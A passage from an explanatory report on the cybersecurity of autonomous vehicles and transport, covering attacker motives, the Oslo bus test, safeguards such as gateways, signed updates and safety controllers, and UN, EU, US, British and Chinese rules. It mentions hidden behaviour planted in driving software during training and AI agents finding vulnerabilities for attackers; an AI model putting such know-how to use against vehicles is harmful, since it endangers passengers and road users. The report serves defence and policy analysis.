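If Niebezpiecznik is right about Poland, pranksters account for a large share of the rail cases. They have little money and use whatever is unprotected. Most don't want to hurt anyone, but they could do so by accident if they don't know what happens when a switch moves under a tram. Such accidents are more likely with an autonomous machine, because nobody aboard can correct for the prankster's mistake.

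Stopping a fleet is enough for extortionists to get a ransom, and a crash would bring far more police attention without raising the ransom much. In October 2022, criminals broke into a supplier of the Danish railway company DSB, and the supplier shut down its servers. Reuters reported at the time that DSB's trains stood still for several hours because the drivers had lost an app that shows them speed limits and track works. The app only gives information, but the drivers weren't allowed to drive without it. A robotaxi company would also be an attractive target, because its cars earn nothing while they wait for a server.

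Terrorists want casualties and publicity, so they are the attackers most likely to prefer a crash to a standstill. But no terrorist organization carried out any of the attacks described here, and such groups have physical methods that are cheap and well tried.

### States

Governments have more time and money than any of these attackers, and often more reason to stay hidden. Triton is the best-documented example of a government attack, if the American indictment is correct. False satellite signals probably ran a container ship aground in the Red Sea. Those signals also seem to have come from somebody with military equipment, although nobody has identified the transmitter.

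In several other cases, there is little more than suspicion that a state was responsible. Iran blames Israel and the United States, and Polish officials suspected Russia. Notes from Poland quotes Żaryn as saying that many incidents might be due to Russian secret services, but that there was "no reason to sow panic."

A state that wants to put pressure on a rival without starting a war may well prefer disruption to deaths. Delaying trains or stranding ships is easier to deny than killing people, and less likely to provoke retaliation. Those reasons largely disappear during a war, so we can't infer from a peacetime record of mild attacks how the same government would use the same access in a conflict.

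### Suppliers under pressure

A manufacturer can often disable its own vehicles without hacking them. Most modern vehicles accept *over-the-air updates*, new software sent by radio, and many have a function that lets the maker immobilize a stolen car. The NIS Cooperation Group reports that in 2022 a tractor maker remotely disabled machines stolen during the war in Ukraine, presumably with the owners' approval. The same link would also work if a government forced the maker to use it against the owners.

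The EU assessment covers 107 risks. National experts rated the impact and likelihood of each, and 14 risks received the highest combination given, a "critical" impact with a "medium" likelihood.

| Where the risk lies | Top risks | What could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Driving software | 3 | Someone deceives it, breaks into it from another part of the vehicle, or plants hidden behavior while training it |
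| Vehicle controls | 3 | Radio interference disrupts driving, batteries burn, or control units misbehave |
| Communications | 1 | An attacker uses them to reach other systems |
| Sensors | 2 | An attacker uses them to reach other systems, or the reverse |
| Charging equipment | 1 | It overcharges a battery, which may explode |
| Servers and updates | 2 | Malicious code arrives in an update or a shared software library |
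| Suppliers | 2 | A hostile state forces a carmaker or parts maker to manipulate the fleet |

The EU's existing approval rules for new vehicle types cover ten of the 14 risks, provided that everyone applies them properly. The other four are the charging risk and the three that involve a hostile state (the two in the last row, plus the hidden behavior in the driving software). The rules require a manufacturer to secure its updates against outsiders. They don't help much if the manufacturer is the attacker, because it also checks what the updates contain, and a valid digital signature identifies the sender without showing that the software is safe.

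The group recommends that the EU reduce its dependence on high-risk suppliers, especially for driving software, communications and vehicle controls that accept remote updates. The assessment is not binding.

Fourteen risks tied for first place, so the scores give no reason to worry more about suppliers than about batteries. The group's own text also calls abuse by a supplier "not highly likely" and a "black swan," which doesn't quite fit its medium likelihood score. The risk ranks so high because a carmaker already has remote access to every vehicle it has sold, so the consequences could be severe.

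### The remote access in Oslo's buses

In 2025, Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, put two electric buses inside a mountain, cut off from outside signals, and examined their connections. One was a new bus from the Chinese maker Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch maker VDL.

Yutong could reach the control system for the bus's battery and power supply over the mobile network, according to Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*. In theory, this let the company stop the bus or make it unusable. The cameras had no internet connection, so they couldn't send pictures. Experts also found weaknesses in a Chinese update platform that Yutong uses, and the provider has since fixed them.

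The VDL could not receive updates by radio. The test compared only one Dutch bus with one Chinese bus, and one was newer than the other. The difference could therefore come from the year rather than the country, so the test doesn't show that Dutch buses are safe and Chinese ones aren't.

Later accounts of the test make stronger claims than Ruter did. Ruter wrote that the access could be exploited in theory. The NIS Cooperation Group describes an undisclosed function that lets the manufacturer stop the vehicle. *Vehicles with OTA Capabilities* (2026), an RSIS commentary, says Ruter concluded that the buses posed a national security risk. Ruter found a way for Yutong to stop a bus, but did not report that the company had ever used it or planned to.

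The buses have human drivers, as Fortune (2025) points out. If the power failed, a driver could probably still pull over, much as the reporter in the Jeep could still steer and brake. Ruter doesn't describe any remote access to the steering. It compares today's buses with a car from 2016 and expects the danger to grow as buses gain driver assistance and autonomy. For now, the bus has only one connection to the outside, which makes it fairly easy to isolate. Ruter is also setting up a delay so that its staff can inspect updates before the bus receives them.

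### Why hack a car at all?

In Nice in 2016, a man drove a rented truck into a crowd and killed 86 people. He needed a driving license and a credit card. Sceptics of warnings about hacked vehicles cite attacks like this and ask why anyone who wants to kill would spend months studying a car's software.

In November 2025, attackers physically damaged a railway line in Poland. A train driver came upon the damage, stopped and raised the alarm. The foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, called the attack state terrorism aimed at human casualties, according to DW's *Poland accuses Russia of carrying out state terrorism*. If he is right that Russia was behind it and meant to kill people, then a government with skilled hackers chose to attack the track rather than the railway's computers.

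The usual answer is that remote attacks offer scale, distance and deniability. These are worth taking separately, because the evidence for them is uneven.

*Scale* is a matter of cost:

cost per vehicle = cost of developing the attack ÷ number of vehicles + cost of reaching each one

Suppose an attack takes 2,000 hours to develop, about a year's work for one person. To take control of a single vehicle, it would be far easier to rent a truck. But spread over 1,000 cars, the work comes to two hours per car, and no terrorist group could find 1,000 drivers. This holds only if each additional car takes almost no extra work, as was the case for the mowers with their shared password. Nobody has yet carried out a harmful attack on this scale, so the advantage remains theoretical.

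In transport, the attacks that moved or stopped something were mostly local, while those that could have come from anywhere mostly interfered with information. The attackers in Łódź, Poland and Taiwan used short-lived radio or infrared signals and had to be within range. In Iran the intruders worked through the network, perhaps from abroad, and are reported to have reached only displays and office systems. Triton shows that remote attacks aren't always limited to information.

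Attacks made from near the tracks were harder to deny. Police found the boy in Łódź within days, the two men in Białystok within hours and the student in Taiwan within a month, and all four had kept equipment at home. There are two competing suspects for the attack on the Iranian stations, and no one has been identified as the source of the Red Sea signals.

The sceptics are probably right about people acting alone and about most terrorists. Their argument is much weaker against a state or a supplier, which can afford the development cost, may already have access, and has a lot to lose by getting caught. Autonomy also changes the comparison with the truck attack in Nice, which needed a driver willing to die. Very few people are, and a group that could take over a driverless truck would not need to find one.

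### What AI does to the skill required

Two of the rail attacks took so little skill that AI could hardly have made them easier, because the systems accepted commands from anyone. Instructions for sending the Polish stop signal were public, and the boy in Łódź needed only basic electronics knowledge and some trespassing for his 2008 attack.

Miller and Valasek were two of the best people in the field, yet they needed many months to break into the Jeep, and spent much of that time working out what unfamiliar software did. AI is good at this kind of work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which an international panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published in February, cites a competition in which an AI agent found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software. The report also found strong evidence that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in their attacks.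 In at least one case, people stepped in only for the important decisions. The panel knew of no attack that AI had carried out alone from start to finish, but that was ten months ago, and models have improved a great deal since.

AI reduces the first term in the cost formula, the work of developing the attack. This matters most to an attacker with a single target. Cutting that work from 2,000 hours to 100 saves 1,900 hours for someone who wants to harm one person, but less than two hours per vehicle for someone who can already reach 1,000. Cheap AI could therefore undermine the sceptics' argument where it is strongest, in the case of the lone attacker.

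A language model helps less with getting access. An attacker still needs a way in to each vehicle and usually a car of the same model to practice on, and some attacks on railways need a person near the line. Defenders can use the same tools, and some car engineers already use them to find attack paths. The panel left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more. For vehicles, the answer may depend on how quickly a fix reaches cars already on the road, and the Jeep recall suggests that this can be slow.

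On December 5, 2026, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

Vehicles check a cryptographic signature to confirm that an update comes from the manufacturer. Anyone who could forge that signature could send software updates to the fleet as a supplier can. But the two companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods, so it is unknown whether the weaknesses affect any of the signatures that vehicles use.

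## What limits the harm once a system has been hacked?

An attacker might take control of a computer inside the vehicle by forging an update, stealing a password or finding a flaw that nobody else knew about. To injure someone, the attacker still has to get a harmful command to an actuator before a person or another part of the vehicle stops it. The most valuable safeguards then are those that keep working when the main computer is sending the wrong commands.

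### Keeping the intruder away from the brakes

Carmakers can put the entertainment system and the driving controls on separate networks, joined only by a *gateway*, a small computer that passes approved messages and blocks the rest. The touchscreen can then receive the car's speed but can't send a steering command. The Jeep that Miller and Valasek hacked had no such barrier, so breaking into its radio eventually let them control its brakes.

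A gateway's software can also have flaws. According to the NIS Cooperation Group, researchers in 2023 started from the Bluetooth connection of a popular car model and gained full control of its internal networks. They exploited a chain of several weaknesses, getting past the security gateway in the last step. The gateway made the attack longer and harder but did not prevent it.

Complete separation is impossible for a robotaxi, because destinations and advice from remote staff arrive by radio and are supposed to affect where the car goes. Designers can still limit what those messages can tell the car to do. If the car accepts "go to this address" but has no message for "turn the wheel ten degrees," an intruder on that channel has much less control over the car.

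### Signed updates

A vehicle that checks signatures rejects any update changed after the manufacturer signed it with its secret key. This mainly keeps attackers out, but when every component checks its own software, an intruder who already controls one component can't simply rewrite the software of the next. Miller and Valasek reached the Jeep's controls by altering the software of a second component, and a signature check there would have blocked that step.

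Manufacturers also use updates to remove an intruder. EU approval rules require an authenticated update process that can return a vehicle to an earlier version or a safe state if something goes wrong. But an earlier version may contain the hole that the update closed, and a careless update can undo a repair, as when a Yarbo update restored the shared password on its mowers. Checking an update's signature doesn't help if the attacker has stolen the signing key, works for the manufacturer, or is exploiting a flaw in genuine software.

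### Sensors that check each other

A plausibility check compares readings that should agree according to the laws of physics. A car traveling at 50 km/h covers about 139 meters in ten seconds. If the wheel sensors show that speed but the satellite position shifts by 200 meters in that time, at least one of the two readings is wrong. The check works against break-ins as well as spoofing, as long as the attacker controls only one of the two sources.

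When two data sources disagree, the vehicle can't tell from the disagreement alone which one is false. With three, it can outvote a single false source, unless they all depend on the same clock or position estimate. The vehicle then has to respond. The NIS Cooperation Group lists the fallbacks that the rules expect when an attacker has compromised a sensor: driving on with reduced functions, handing over to the driver, or shutting the system down. A driverless car can't hand over to a driver, so it has only the other two.

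False alarms limit how sensitive the checks can be. Suppose a car runs a check ten times a second, or 36,000 times an hour, and one check in a million gives a false alarm, which works out to one about every 28 hours of driving. A fleet of 1,000 cars would have 36 an hour, and if each one forced a stop, the safeguard would cause more disruption than most attacks. Designers therefore have to tolerate small disagreements, and a patient attacker can stay below the threshold by building up the error slowly.

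Another approach is to watch the car from outside. In a project that the University of Minnesota described in April 2026, researchers used roadside sensors to spot unusual vehicle behavior without relying on any data from the vehicles. Hacking a car doesn't let an intruder change what these sensors record. The sensors can't brake the car, but the researchers suggest that such a system could one day warn nearby human drivers so they can keep their distance.

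### A simple controller with the last word

A car can contain about 200 million lines of code, far too many for anyone to check thoroughly. Engineers can add a second, much smaller controller that doesn't try to drive. It only tests whether the main computer's commands are safe, and overrules them if they aren't. One such rule is that the clear road ahead must always be at least

speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

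At 60 km/h, with half a second to react and braking at 7 meters per second squared, the stopping distance is 28 meters. If the gap is shorter, the small controller brakes, whatever the main computer commands.

Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a more elaborate version in a driving simulator. Their system, RAIL, calculates a risk score ten times a second from three warning signs, each between 0 and 1. Sign *a* rises when the car's actual path bends differently from the planned one, *b* when a collision is near, and *c* when the lidar data looks abnormal:

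risk = 1 − (1 − 0.3a) × (1 − 0.4b) × (1 − 0.3c)

Above a score of 0.3, RAIL mixes the main software's command with a cautious one, which may limit the steering, brake or cap the speed:

final command = (1 − α) × main command + α × cautious command

The automatic safeguard's share of control, α, grows with the risk, so the safeguard gradually takes over from the main software. A human can overrule both at any time.

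The researchers attacked the simulated car in two ways. They shifted its steering or acceleration by up to half of the full range for five seconds at a time, and they added a phantom obstacle to its lidar data, 4 meters ahead of the car. The table compares RAIL with two other trained driving systems. The figures are percentages of attacked trips.

| System | False commands: crashed or left the road | False commands: human took over | Phantom obstacle: crashed or left the road | Phantom obstacle: human took over |
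|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (standard training) | 62 | 85 | 23 | 21 |
| HAIM (trained with human corrections) | 65 | 74 | 20 | 17 |
| RAIL | 34 | 37 | 11 | 3 |

Attacks did roughly half as much harm with RAIL as with HAIM, but a third of those that used false commands still succeeded. The simulated drivers were also far worse than a commercial robotaxi. Even without an attack, RAIL completed only 85 percent of its test trips, while the human expert completed all of them.

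The test was easier on RAIL than a real intruder might be, because the false commands entered before the safety layer, which could still correct them. It couldn't correct the commands of an attacker who reached the safety layer itself, or the wiring between it and the brakes. The intruders at the Saudi petrochemical plant targeted that kind of equipment. A phantom obstacle is also easy to notice, because it both disturbs the lidar and makes a collision look near. If an attacker hides a pedestrian instead, the collision sign stays low. An abnormal lidar reading alone, even at full strength, gives a score of exactly 0.3, which isn't above the threshold.

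A safety controller limits harm only to the extent that it is independent of the hacked system. Ideally, it has its own sensor and power supply and accepts no updates by radio. That makes it expensive and hard to repair, which may tempt manufacturers to connect it anyway.

### Proving that software is correct

Another advantage of a small controller is that mathematicians can prove properties of its program. Such a proof, called *formal verification*, shows that the program has a stated property for every input the proof covers, whereas testing tries only some of them. For example, a proof might show that the steering never accepts a parking command when the vehicle is moving faster than 10 km/h.

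The method used to be too slow for most products. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. AI can now write some of these proofs, as Anthropic and the company Theorem showed in October 2026.

Intruders often use memory errors to move from one component to the next, so proofs that rule out these errors could block many of the routes that gateways are meant to guard. If proofs took less work, it could also become practical to verify a whole safety controller. But a proof covers only the properties written in the specification. Proven software will still brake for an obstacle that isn't there if its specification requires braking for whatever the lidar detects, and it will still accept commands from someone who has stolen a valid password.

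### Limits that software cannot change

The surest way to prevent a dangerous movement is to build a machine that can't make it. A mower with a weak drive motor can't chase anyone, even if an attacker controls it. The NIS Cooperation Group notes that vehicle control systems often include physical fail-safes, such as overheating protection for the electronic units that control the engine.

Mechanical limits work best on machines that always do the same job. A steering system shows why they are harder to apply to cars. For a car with 3 meters between its axles, the sideways acceleration is approximately

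speed² × tan(wheel angle) ÷ 3

A limit on steering angle has to tighten as the car's speed rises. At 10 km/h, turning the front wheels by 30 degrees produces a sideways acceleration of about 1.5 meters per second squared, which is ordinary for parking. At 100 km/h, turning them by half a degree produces 2.2 meters per second squared, enough to carry the car from the middle of its lane to the line in under a second. A fixed stop that still allowed parking would therefore give no useful protection on the highway. A limit that changes with speed usually depends on software and a speed sensor again, and an attacker can target both. The German road-works vehicle could have a strict steering limit in automated operation because it never exceeded 12 km/h.

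### An emergency stop within reach

An emergency button on factory machinery is normally wired to cut the power directly, without relying on software. Makris says an attacker can release the emergency stop on Yarbo's mower, so it protects against a malfunction but not an intruder.

In most cars, the brake pedal is the closest thing to a hardwired stop, because it pushes fluid toward the brakes even when the electronics fail. An attacker may still be able to interfere, as when the hacked Jeep ended up in a ditch. In June 2026, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) moved to drop the pedal requirement for fully automated vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *NHTSA Dropping Manual Brake Pedal Requirement for Fully Automated Vehicles* (2026). This would help Tesla introduce the Cybercab, a robotaxi without traditional controls. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, said the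 agency wants to keep the same performance requirements and remove only the parts that restrict design, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

His argument makes sense for ordinary driving, since nobody sits ready at the pedal, and a child or a frightened passenger could press it at a bad moment. It makes less sense once the car has been hacked, because the pedal doesn't go through the computer that the attacker controls. A braking performance test on a car that hasn't been hacked won't reveal the loss of that protection. A hardwired stop button for passengers could replace the pedal, though someone would have to decide what the car should do when a passenger presses it in the middle lane.

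### A stop can be the dangerous part

Nearly all these safeguards end by putting the vehicle in its minimal risk condition, which means it is stopped. In a car park, a stopped car is about as safe as a car can be. A driver approaching at 10 km/h, who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 7 meters per second squared, needs 5 meters to stop. On a motorway at 100 km/h, the same driver needs 97 meters and has to realize in time that the car ahead isn't moving.

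The danger also grows the longer a car stays stopped in traffic. Suppose 1,500 vehicles an hour use the lane and one driver in 10,000 fails to avoid a stationary car. Over half an hour, 750 drivers approach the car, and the chance that at least one hits it is about 7 percent. If an attacker stops 100 cars in similar places for that long, we would expect seven or eight collisions. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why a fleet-wide stop like the one in Wuhan can't be considered harmless just because each car did what its designers intended.

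Stopping somewhere better requires more of the vehicle to be working:

| Where the car stops | What it needs | Main danger that remains |
|---|---|---|
| In its lane | Brakes | Other vehicles hit it, or can't get past |
| On the shoulder | Brakes, steering and a reliable view of the lane and shoulder | The shoulder is narrow or blocked |
| At the next exit or car park | Nearly everything, including the map and position | The car keeps driving while hacked |

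A hacked car may be unable to identify which of its parts are still reliable, whereas after a component failure it can use whatever still works. The more parts the attacker might control, the stronger the case for the crudest fallback, stopping in the lane, even though that is the most dangerous place to stop. Shinde and colleagues, who proposed rating driverless vehicles by their backup systems, put a car whose only fallback may be a stop in its lane in the second-worst of their four classes. The worst class is for cars that have no fallback or whose fallback ends in an unacceptable new risk. They also propose that engineers record where the car came to rest in each test, so that stopping in a dangerous place doesn't count as a success.

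A car can stop in worse places than a motorway. On November 17, 2026, a driverless Waymo got stranded on trolley tracks in San Diego with the crossing gates down and the warning lights flashing, according to The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks*. It got clear by reversing through the gate arm, and no train hit it. Breaking the gate arm was the right thing to do, but a rule to stay put whenever in doubt would have kept the car on the tracks.

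A car also can't stay stopped forever. Dozens of Waymo's cars got stuck in traffic after the July 4 fireworks in San Francisco, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Nobody was hurt, but a car with a flat battery can't move for an ambulance, even if its software is working again.

### Trapped by a cautious car

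People can exploit a self-driving car's caution without hacking it. In January 2026, a man in San Francisco stepped in front of a Waymo carrying Doug Fulop and two others. He punched the windows, tried to lift the car and shouted that he wanted to kill them for giving money to a robot. The car stayed stopped because he was too close. The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026) reports that the passengers called Waymo, which refused to direct the car away while someone was standing nearby. The software doesn't allow passengers to take the wheel. After about six minutes, bystanders distracted the man and the car left.

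In another attack on May 9, two men set upon a Waymo at a stoplight, and one of them kept it from moving by grabbing the bumper. While they smashed the windows, remote support declined the passenger's request to move the car, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599*. The passenger, Sherman Watson, was in the front seat but couldn't sound the horn. Barmann (2026) reports in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* that the attack lasted about ten minutes.

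The Star points out that a taxi driver would have driven off. But when five men on e-bikes surrounded Anders Sorman-Nilsson's Waymo in Los Angeles, he said he felt safe behind locked doors and that a driver might have panicked or made things worse. Waymo says such attacks are rare.

Letting remote staff override the rule would probably have helped Fulop, but it would also give an attacker with a stolen operator login a way to move a car while somebody is standing against it. The rule that trapped these passengers would help stop a hacked car from running over a pedestrian. A middle option might be to let staff move the car only at walking pace, along a path that its own sensors show to be clear. That might have worked against a man who kept circling the car, but probably not against one holding on to the bumper.

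### A stop command for the whole fleet

If someone hacks a moving fleet, its operator needs a way to stop it remotely. The same need can arise without a hacker. In May, a Waymo carrying Elliot Slade drove through the cones into a construction zone on Highway 101, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026). The car sped up while a highway patrol car chased it and officers shouted "Stop Waymo," and it later took an exit. If the officers had had a stop command, they could have ended the chase in seconds.

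A remote stop command is also an obvious target for attackers. The Polish railway's radio stop is the extreme case, since anyone with cheap equipment could send it. Proper authentication would keep out pranksters, but an insider or someone who has broken into the control center would have the credentials.

Designers can make misuse less harmful by limiting what the stop command does. Some carmakers' theft services already work this way. The NIS Cooperation Group lists Nissan's, which can prevent a stolen car from starting, and Stellantis's, which can disable the engine once the car has stopped. A false command to either would strand someone but wouldn't stop a car in traffic. For a robotaxi, the command could be to pull over at the next suitable place. That protects passengers from a false alarm, but it relies on driving software that the attacker may have hacked.

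An operator could also limit how many cars the system can stop per minute. At ten a minute, an attacker would need 100 minutes to stop 1,000 cars, and staff would probably notice long before then. But if the cars themselves are under attack, the operator would also need 100 minutes to stop them all, so no single limit suits both emergencies. The operator could allow a faster stop when two people approve it, which protects against one stolen login and adds a delay of perhaps a minute.

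### What a person can still do

Remote staff can do little about the first seconds of an attack. In Wuhan, even the passenger who got through sooner waited almost 20 seconds for an agent, and a car at 50 km/h travels 278 meters in 20 seconds. Once the vehicle has stopped, staff can talk to passengers, call the police and work out a route past the obstruction, provided the attacker hasn't changed what they see on their screens. In a case study, the University of Minnesota's project secured the data link between an automated vehicle and its remote control station. This addresses the weakness for one vehicle and its operator, but not the shortage of operators when hundreds of cars need help at once.

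A passenger notices a problem sooner. Slade knew at once that his car shouldn't be among the cones, but knowing this didn't give him control of it. No passenger can take over a car that has no pedals or steering wheel. Even in a car with controls, the passenger may be asleep, and people often take taxis because they are drunk or unable to drive.

As the risk of an intrusion rises, RAIL gives more authority to an automatic safeguard and keeps the human as a last resort. This cuts the need for human takeovers by half or more compared with HAIM. The division makes sense because a computer can respond within a tenth of a second, while a person is better at deciding what to do in the minutes after that. But it still needs a person who is watching, and most robotaxis don't have one.

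### What the UN regulations require

Most of the binding rules on vehicle cybersecurity come from a United Nations forum, whose regulations the EU writes into its *type approval*, the official check that a model must pass before it goes on sale. Three of them matter most here:

| UN Regulation | What the manufacturer must do | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 155 | Manage cyber risks throughout the vehicle's life, including those from suppliers, and plan for incidents | How much harm a hacked vehicle can still do |
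| 156 | Run a certified process for secure software updates, with a new assessment at least every three years | Whether a genuine update is itself harmful |
| 157 | For Level 3 motorway driving, monitor the driver, hand over safely and record data | Attacks that the software doesn't notice |

Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to show how they detect, prevent and monitor sensor spoofing. But approval depends mostly on their processes and evidence, and they choose the safeguards themselves, so a car could pass with or without a hardwired brake override.

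Regulation 157 normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond to a request to take over before the car begins to stop by itself. At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 meters in that time. This is ample time when the system detects that it has reached its limits, but it doesn't help against false data that looks normal, because the car never issues the request.

On June 24, 2026, the UNECE forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, trucks and some light four-wheelers (GlobalAutoRegs). Manufacturers must present structured evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. They must also have their safety management audited and monitor how the vehicles perform on the road (UN News, 2026). The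 system must drive at least as well as a competent human.

It is unclear whether the regulation applies anywhere yet. Autonomous Vehicle International reported in an undated article that it would enter into force in about a month. According to the official United Nations notice (2026), a regulation doesn't take effect in countries that object to it or give notice that they won't apply it from the date it enters into force.

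The forum also prepared a companion text for countries outside this system, including the United States and China. It requires a vehicle to bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition" if its backup driver doesn't respond, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the security company AUTOCRYPT. A GlobalAutoRegs record shows that in May, drafters replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" with that term in a table. The new term is more accurate because stopping in a motorway lane reduces one risk but doesn't make the total risk as low as possible. The text relies on the principles of Regulations 155 and 156 for cybersecurity, so it has the same gaps.

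### What the EU adds

The EU has had its own technical rules for driverless vehicles since 2022, covering tests, cybersecurity, data recording and incident reporting. Its newer Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products, exempts vehicles because Regulation 155 already covers them, but it applies to some components that companies sell separately, such as software.

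The EU assessment of January 2026 recommends less dependence on suppliers that a hostile state could pressure. It also recommends that member states buy from several vendors, adopt national rules for excluding high-risk ones, and share information about incidents, and that manufacturers harden their servers. Most of these measures are meant to keep attackers out. The one that would help most after a break-in is probably using the assessment's risks as scenarios in emergency exercises, since cities and operators could then practice for a fleet that stops or can't be trusted.

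### Rules in the United States

The United States has no equivalent of Regulation 155. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA's cybersecurity guidance is voluntary. The agency plans tests of driverless cars' "behavioral competencies," such as handling roadworks, and wants to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends. In *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*, the US Department of Transportation promised in September 2026 that these would be the first safety standards for what automated vehicles can do. As of early December the standards were still only planned, and a car could pass every such test and still be easy to hack.

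Regulators have paid more attention to stopped cars. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* reports that the federal government said a driverless vehicle that can't deal safely with emergency crews is a danger to the public. Morrison pointed out that crews don't bring extra people to drive a car out of the way. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, asked California for rules on emergencies and major events that would require companies to prove, before they deploy, that they can keep traffic moving. Rules like these would limit the damage from a forced stop, whether or not an attacker caused it.

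Washington has gone furthest in restricting software by its origin. A Commerce Department rule from January 2025 bans passenger cars whose connectivity or automated driving software has certain links to China or Russia, starting with the 2027 model year. A ban on connectivity hardware follows for 2030. Ford has asked for permission to keep importing the Lincoln Nautilus, which it builds in China (AsiaOne, *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses*, 2026). The car has software installed in China (Bea, *This government rule is the reason several foreign-made EVs are banned*, 2026). On December 4, 2026, Vimal reported a bipartisan agreement on a broader bill that would phase in bans on vehicles and connected technology from January 2027 (*US lawmakers agree to ban vehicles tied to China and foreign adversaries*).

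These bans address the supplier problem that European type approval misses. They remove one group of potential attackers, the companies that a hostile government could pressure. They do not limit what any other attacker could do with an American, Japanese or German car, and they may mislead buyers into thinking that a car without Chinese software is secure.

### Britain and China

Britain applies the UN regulations and has its own law, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The act requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Vehicles that travel without a responsible person aboard need a licensed operator, whom the authorities can hold responsible when a fleet stops. In 2025, the government planned to allow pilot services from spring 2026 and to bring the whole act into force in the second half of 2027. Until then, operators work under interim arrangements.

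China's mandatory national standards for vehicle cybersecurity and software updates took effect in January 2026, starting with new models. They cover much the same topics as UN Regulations 155 and 156. Driverless services operate largely under local permits, which the national government can withhold, as it did for several months after the Wuhan stoppage. Withholding permits keeps a fleet from growing while investigators look for the cause, but it doesn't make the cars already on the road stop in safer places. Unless the cause is published, other operators can't check whether their own cars would stop the same way.
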